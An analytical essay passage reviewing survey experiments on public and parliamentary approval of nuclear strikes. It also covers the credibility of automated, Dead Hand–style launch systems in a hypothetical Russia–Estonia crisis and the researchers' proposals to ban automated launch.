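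The lack of a statistically significant difference also does not show that there is no difference. About 200 people read each version of the first experiment, so the margin of error on the gap between France and the United States is roughly 10 points either way. Pooling the three experiments gives a gap of about three points in favour of the respondents' own country and makes a gap much above seven unlikely. This is evidence against a huge public backlash, at least in these scenarios.

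Dulles, though, was worried about how foreigners would judge an American strike, and only the Indian experiment measured that. A war over Berlin would also have been fought against a nuclear power close to the allies whose opinion concerned him. Neither the Islamic State nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons in the scenarios, and Schwartz expects support to be lower when the target could.

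The high approval rates are Schwartz's main evidence against a nuclear "taboo", a prohibition so strong that people do not consider breaking it. Critics of earlier surveys had objected that respondents could choose only between a nuclear strike and a costly ground war, so Schwartz added a question about withdrawal. Only about a third preferred a nuclear strike on the Iranian city to withdrawing, and 40.1% preferred an American strike to continuing the ground war. Many people who would approve of a strike after the decision would therefore not have chosen it. Schwartz thinks approval is the more relevant figure, because leaders care less about which policy people would have picked beforehand.

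The fourth experiment compared nuclear with conventional attacks on the lab. Among Americans, 72.8% approved of a conventional American strike and 62.9% approved of a nuclear one. For Russian strikes, the figures work out at about 49% for conventional and 47% for nuclear. Russia would therefore gain little American approval by using conventional weapons instead of nuclear ones, although respondents were judging an attack on a terrorist group, not on Ukraine or a NATO country.

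### Do officials respond as voters do?

Leaders in real crises can explain why they backed down, but a short survey scenario may leave out such explanations. Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found in 2012 that the public punishes presidents less for backing down if they justify it with new information. Leaders who expect heavy punishment may also avoid making threats they would have to abandon. The women who make threats could then be those most willing to carry them out, so the penalty that Schwartz and Blair measured would rarely appear in the historical record.

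However, officials decide whether to yield to a threat or launch a weapon. The best general evidence that they resemble the public is Kertzer's review of 162 paired experiments, which Schwartz cites. In over 98% of the pairs, the effect ran in the same direction for both groups. This supports using public surveys to learn whether, say, perceived madness makes a threat more or less believable, but not to estimate how many officials would approve of a nuclear strike. For example, approval could be 54% among voters and 15% among officials, and still fall in both groups when Russia is the attacker. Schwartz's case against a taboo depends on the level of approval, so it applies mainly to the public, as he acknowledges.

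Public opinion can still influence officials who don't share it. In an experiment by Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo, members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public supported it, because they feared the political consequences of defying voters. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog 2025) describes a similar experiment on nuclear weapons, which varied the level of public support for a strike. The participants were British parliamentarians and British and American government employees in policy roles. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), public support made the participants significantly more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. It also made other countries' nuclear threats seem more credible to them.

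Schwartz's nuclear findings could make officials either more or less cautious. He wants leaders to conclude that public opinion is a weak safeguard and to avoid nuclear threats and arms races. But he also notes that policymakers may change their minds if they learn that foreign publics are less hostile to nuclear use than they had assumed. Officials who learn this could become less cautious because they no longer expect their allies to desert them.

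## Survey experiments on nuclear threats carried out by machines

A leader could make a nuclear threat believable by handing the launch to a machine instead of acting mad. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz examine an automated system that, once switched on, could launch nuclear weapons without further human action. They find some evidence that threats backed by such a system work better than ordinary nuclear threats, but they think no country should build one.

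### Why nuclear blackmail might fail

Fuhrmann and his co-author Todd Sechser accept that nuclear weapons help a country defend itself, but doubt that nuclear threats help it take anything from others. They gave two reasons in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, part of an exchange with the political scientist Matthew Kroenig on the blog Duck of Minerva. Nuclear weapons are no use for seizing territory, so the target needn't fear that the other side will use them to take what it wants. More importantly, a nuclear strike would do the attacker far more harm than winning most disputes would be worth. They added that scholars who see ways to make such threats credible had mostly speculated about these methods without showing that they work.

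Sceptics point to the Kargil War of 1999. Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped its nuclear weapons would make India accept the new status quo, but India fought back.

Thomas Schelling gave the main reply to this scepticism. A state can't plausibly promise to start a suicidal war on purpose, but it can raise the risk of a war that nobody chooses. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

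### Throwing out the steering wheel

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. This commits the driver more completely than audience costs commit a leader, who can still back down.

Leaders can partly commit themselves to carrying out a nuclear threat by making it in public, putting nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert or letting junior officers launch. But as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, a person must still decide to launch, and may refuse. A computer would carry out the threat unless programmed not to. They therefore predicted that automated threats would be more credible than human-controlled ones, and so more effective.

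Someone still has to build the system, switch it on and leave it on, so Sechser and Fuhrmann's objection returns one step earlier. A leader who would never choose a ruinous war has good reason not to switch on a machine that might start one. Schelling's answer would be that the leader accepts only a risk of war. Let *b* be the chance that the target backs down, *G* the coercing state's gain if it does, and *L* that state's loss from nuclear war. Ignoring accidents, switching on a machine that nobody can switch off is better than making no threat only if

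*b* × *G* > (1 − *b*) × *L*.

If nuclear war would be 99 times as bad for the coercing state as victory would be good, *b* has to exceed 99%. Automation could therefore make a target much more likely to back down and still be a terrible gamble. The odds are better for a leader who keeps a secret override, but that leader hasn't really given up control.

### Dead Hand

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automated system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, and some form of it may still be active. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone activated the system, radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they found one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership. If the link was dead, it gave a lower-level official in a protected bunker the authority to launch.

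Dead Hand thus left the last step to a human and was meant for retaliation. A threat to retaliate is easy to believe, since a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack has much less to lose by striking back. Schwartz and Horowitz ask whether a machine could also help a country that started the war.

Dead Hand's trigger was a nuclear explosion, but an aggressor that wants to keep its opponents out of a war would need a machine that reacts to ordinary military activity, such as approaching aircraft. Such activity is far more common than a nuclear explosion and easier to misread.

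### The Estonian scenario

Respondents read a scenario set in 2030. The war in Ukraine is over, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

Schwartz and Horowitz varied who would carry out the threat. In the non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

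The researchers measured credibility by asking respondents for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line. They measured effectiveness by asking whether respondents would support Britain crossing it along with its allies.

Schwartz and Horowitz consider this test neither too hard nor too easy. Britain has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty commitment to Estonia, and Putin has made nuclear threats over Ukraine without acting on them. But Russia has shown that it will accept enormous losses, and the history of Dead Hand makes the machine more plausible.

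They ran the experiment three times. For the second survey they removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might well have an override. Members of Parliament (MPs) read this milder wording too. Only 117 MPs took part, so each read both versions, in random order, which gives more precise results.

| | 2023 public survey | 2024 public survey | MP survey |
|---|---|---|---|
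| Respondents | 800 Britons | About 1,060 Britons | 117 MPs |
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use | 12.3 points higher with automation | Significantly higher | About 39% either way |
| Support for crossing the red line | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

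Only the 2023 survey supports the whole argument. In that survey, 20% of respondents strongly opposed crossing the red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it. The weaker result on effectiveness in 2024 may be due to the milder wording or to chance.

Schwartz and Horowitz also predicted that automation would backfire on Russia by making Britons feel more threatened, more willing to pay for defence and more opposed to nuclear disarmament. They found no significant effect on any of these. They attribute this to answers already being close to the ends of the scale when humans controlled the nuclear threat. If so, the survey could not have detected much of a backlash, so it is weak evidence that automation doesn't cause one.

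The MPs' 39% is surprisingly low. If a computer would launch at the first sign of a NATO attack, the chance of nuclear use after such an attack should be close to 100%. Most of the MPs apparently thought that someone would override the system, that it would fail, or that Russia was bluffing despite the intelligence reports.

### Explicit and ambiguous threats

Real leaders seldom threaten nuclear war as bluntly as Putin does in the scenario. Before reading either explicit threat, respondents read a vaguer one, in which Putin warns NATO not to attack and says only that Russia could detect an attack. According to the May 2025 version of the study, 35% of respondents in the 2023 survey thought Russia was more likely than not to use nuclear weapons after the vague warning, and 56% thought so after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the red line fell from 54% to 45%. Unlike automation, explicit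 threats also produced a backlash, including more support for a large increase in defence spending.

Everyone read the vague threat first, so some of this change could be a reaction to seeing the threat escalate. The comparison between automated and human-controlled threats doesn't have this problem, because the researchers randomised it.

Among MPs, the relative importance of automation depends on how one scores the answers. On a seven-point scale, making the threat explicit moved the average MP 0.39 points towards opposing a British attack, and automating it added only 0.18. But the share of MPs who supported an attack fell by about 13 percentage points between the vague threat and the automated one, and automation accounts for about nine of those points.

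A difference of nine points amounts to ten or eleven MPs. The 2025 version gives a *p*-value of about 0.04 for the 0.18 shift, so a shift at least that large would occur about 4% of the time if automation made no difference. The test appears to be one-sided, counting only shifts in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Why MPs yielded to a threat they found no more believable

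MPs were more willing to back down when the nuclear threat was automated. Automation was expected to have this effect by making the threat more credible, but the MPs didn't find it more credible, and they didn't think an accident was significantly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations.

One possible explanation is that MPs had the same best guess for both threats but were less sure of it for the automated one, since the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite.

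This explanation works only if MPs dislike not knowing the odds. Many people do, so it could still be right, but the simple model of a rational target doesn't include that dislike. In that model, the target backs down when *p* × *C* > *V*, and only the average estimate of *p* matters. Suppose an MP is sure that the human-controlled threat carries a 39% risk, but thinks the risk from the automated threat is either 9% or 69%, with equal odds. The average is 39% in both cases, so the MP should make the same decision. Pascal's wager doesn't support the explanation either, because if nuclear war is infinitely bad, any risk is reason enough to back down, and the MPs should have yielded to both threats.

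The other explanation is that MPs may have thought they could justify backing down to voters more easily by pointing to something as unprecedented as an automated launch system. That would reduce *V*, what they would lose by giving way, without changing *p*. It also fits Horowitz's earlier finding that voters punish leaders less for backing down when new information justifies it. Researchers could test this explanation by asking MPs how they expect voters to react.

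MPs might also have feared that a computer would keep launching weapons after the first one, whereas Putin might stop. That fear would raise *C*, but the survey included no question about it.

Credibility may not be the main mechanism among the public either. According to the 2025 version, it accounts for just over a quarter of the effect of threat type on willingness to back down in the 2023 survey. Such estimates are shaky because the researchers randomised the type of threat, not people's beliefs about it, but they suggest that the MPs' result is less surprising than it seems.

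### Would a real government believe the threat?

In their August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz explain why a real government, unlike the respondents, might not know whether the system was on. Leaders dislike giving up control, so a claim that they have given it up is suspicious. No state is likely to share the source code, since an enemy could search it for weaknesses. And if automated threats work, states have a reason to pretend they have the system, since they could then make the threat without the danger of running it.

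Several things could still make the claim believable. AI has advanced enough that few people would doubt a state's technical ability to build the system. A leader losing a war may seem desperate enough to use it, and an autocrat who distrusts the army may prefer a computer to a general. A leader who announces the system publicly risks embarrassment if it turns out not to exist. The target may also have spies or intercepted messages that confirm the system exists.

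Schwartz and Horowitz argue that the target needn't be certain the system is on, and that a reasonable chance might be enough. Their surveys didn't test this, since no respondents read about an unconfirmed system. As a rough guide, suppose a government believes the machine is on with probability *q*, and treats the threat as an ordinary one if it is off. Based on the 2023 result, automation then raises the government's estimate of nuclear use by *q* × 12.3 points, which is about six points if *q* is 50% and about one point if *q* is 10%.

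It's also unclear how far the results apply outside Britain. An Estonian would be deciding whether to give up their own country, and an American would be judging a threat against Britain and other European countries. NATO's response would depend on several governments, and the US government's view would matter more than the British government's.

The article's claims are somewhat more confident than the study's. Schwartz and Horowitz write in the article that automation raised, by "over 13" percentage points, the British public's belief that Russia would launch. This figure probably comes from the 2024 public survey, which matches the article's mention of more than 1,000 British citizens. It can't come from the 2023 survey, which found a 12.3-point increase in that belief, although it also found an increase of over 13 points in the perceived risk of an accident. Respondents in the 2024 public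 survey were not significantly more willing to back down. The article combines the public's increased belief in the threat with the MPs' increased willingness to yield to it, although neither group showed both effects. Schwartz and Horowitz do report that the MPs found automated threats no more believable, and they call the changes "meaningful but modest".

### Why they oppose automated launch

Schwartz and Horowitz worry most that a machine would start a war by mistake. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report the attack to his superiors. A fully automated system would have no officer to make that judgment. Schwartz and Horowitz also fear that, even if a human stayed in charge, automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much, could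 lead the next officer to accept a false alarm.

AI that learns from examples poses a further problem, because there is almost no data on nuclear war to train it on. Poor data misled the Soviet Union even without modern AI. As the 2025 version recounts, Soviet officials used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but fed it mostly data that confirmed their suspicions. This contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983.

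Hackers could also try to set off a launch or prevent one. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, however, have argued that the United States needs its own Dead Hand because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time to respond to an attack. Even relative optimists about AI in nuclear systems mostly want humans to decide whether to launch.

### Advice to governments

In the War on the Rocks article, Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that governments announce in advance that they will punish any state that builds an automated launch system, for instance with economic sanctions. This policy depends on intelligence good enough to detect such a system.

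They also want nuclear-armed states to strengthen their second-strike capability, which they call the surest way to avoid being trapped by an automated threat. This makes sense for states that would automate for defense, since a state confident it can retaliate has little need for a Dead Hand. It is less clear how a stronger second strike would stop a state that wants to use automation to seize territory. The theory depends on the prospect of retaliation having no effect on the computer, so a stronger British arsenal could deter only the leader who decides whether to switch the machine on.

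Schwartz and Horowitz's third proposal is that nuclear-armed states make a binding agreement to prohibit automated launch and also write the ban into their domestic laws. They concede that verifying compliance might be impossible, but think a state would still face worse consequences for cheating if it had made a formal promise.

Governments have already made looser promises of human control. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have now endorsed it in some form, as have India and Pakistan. The study, published in January 2026, lists Russia as the only major nuclear power that had not. Russia has since told the treaty's 2026 review conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

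These states have not agreed on what human control means. The US Defense Department says a human is "in the loop" if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise its targets. Dead Hand might meet a similar definition, because an official in a bunker still had to act, even though the system controlled when that official gained the power to launch. A treaty would have to specify whether such systems count as automated.

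It might also have to cover more than the launch. Daryl Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, argues that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough, since AI could distort the information leaders receive and narrow the options they consider. He wants independent audits and automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Auditors would face the same secrecy that makes Schwartz and Horowitz doubtful about verification.

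In case prevention fails, Schwartz and Horowitz want NATO to run war games and work out how to respond to an automated threat. They think the right response depends on how credible the threat is and how much the territory matters. In the 2025 version, they also suggested that a threatened country could publicly vow not to back down. This would be like both drivers in a game of chicken throwing away their steering wheels, and they acknowledged that it risks escalation.

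### Drones and public trust in machines

Schwartz and Horowitz don't oppose autonomy in drones, where it protects against jamming without the drawbacks of a control cable. The public may also judge drones and automated nuclear weapons differently. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, varying how much autonomy a weapon system had. Autonomy had little effect on whether people thought the system was reliable. In the British surveys, by contrast, automation made people more worried about an accidental nuclear launch. The difference may be due to the stakes, to nationality, or to the fact that Britons were judging a Russian system aimed at them.

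Zwald and colleagues found that people blamed a drone's operator less for killing civilians by mistake when the drone had more autonomy. If governments escape blame in the same way, they will have less reason to insist on the safeguards that Schwartz and Horowitz want for autonomous drones.
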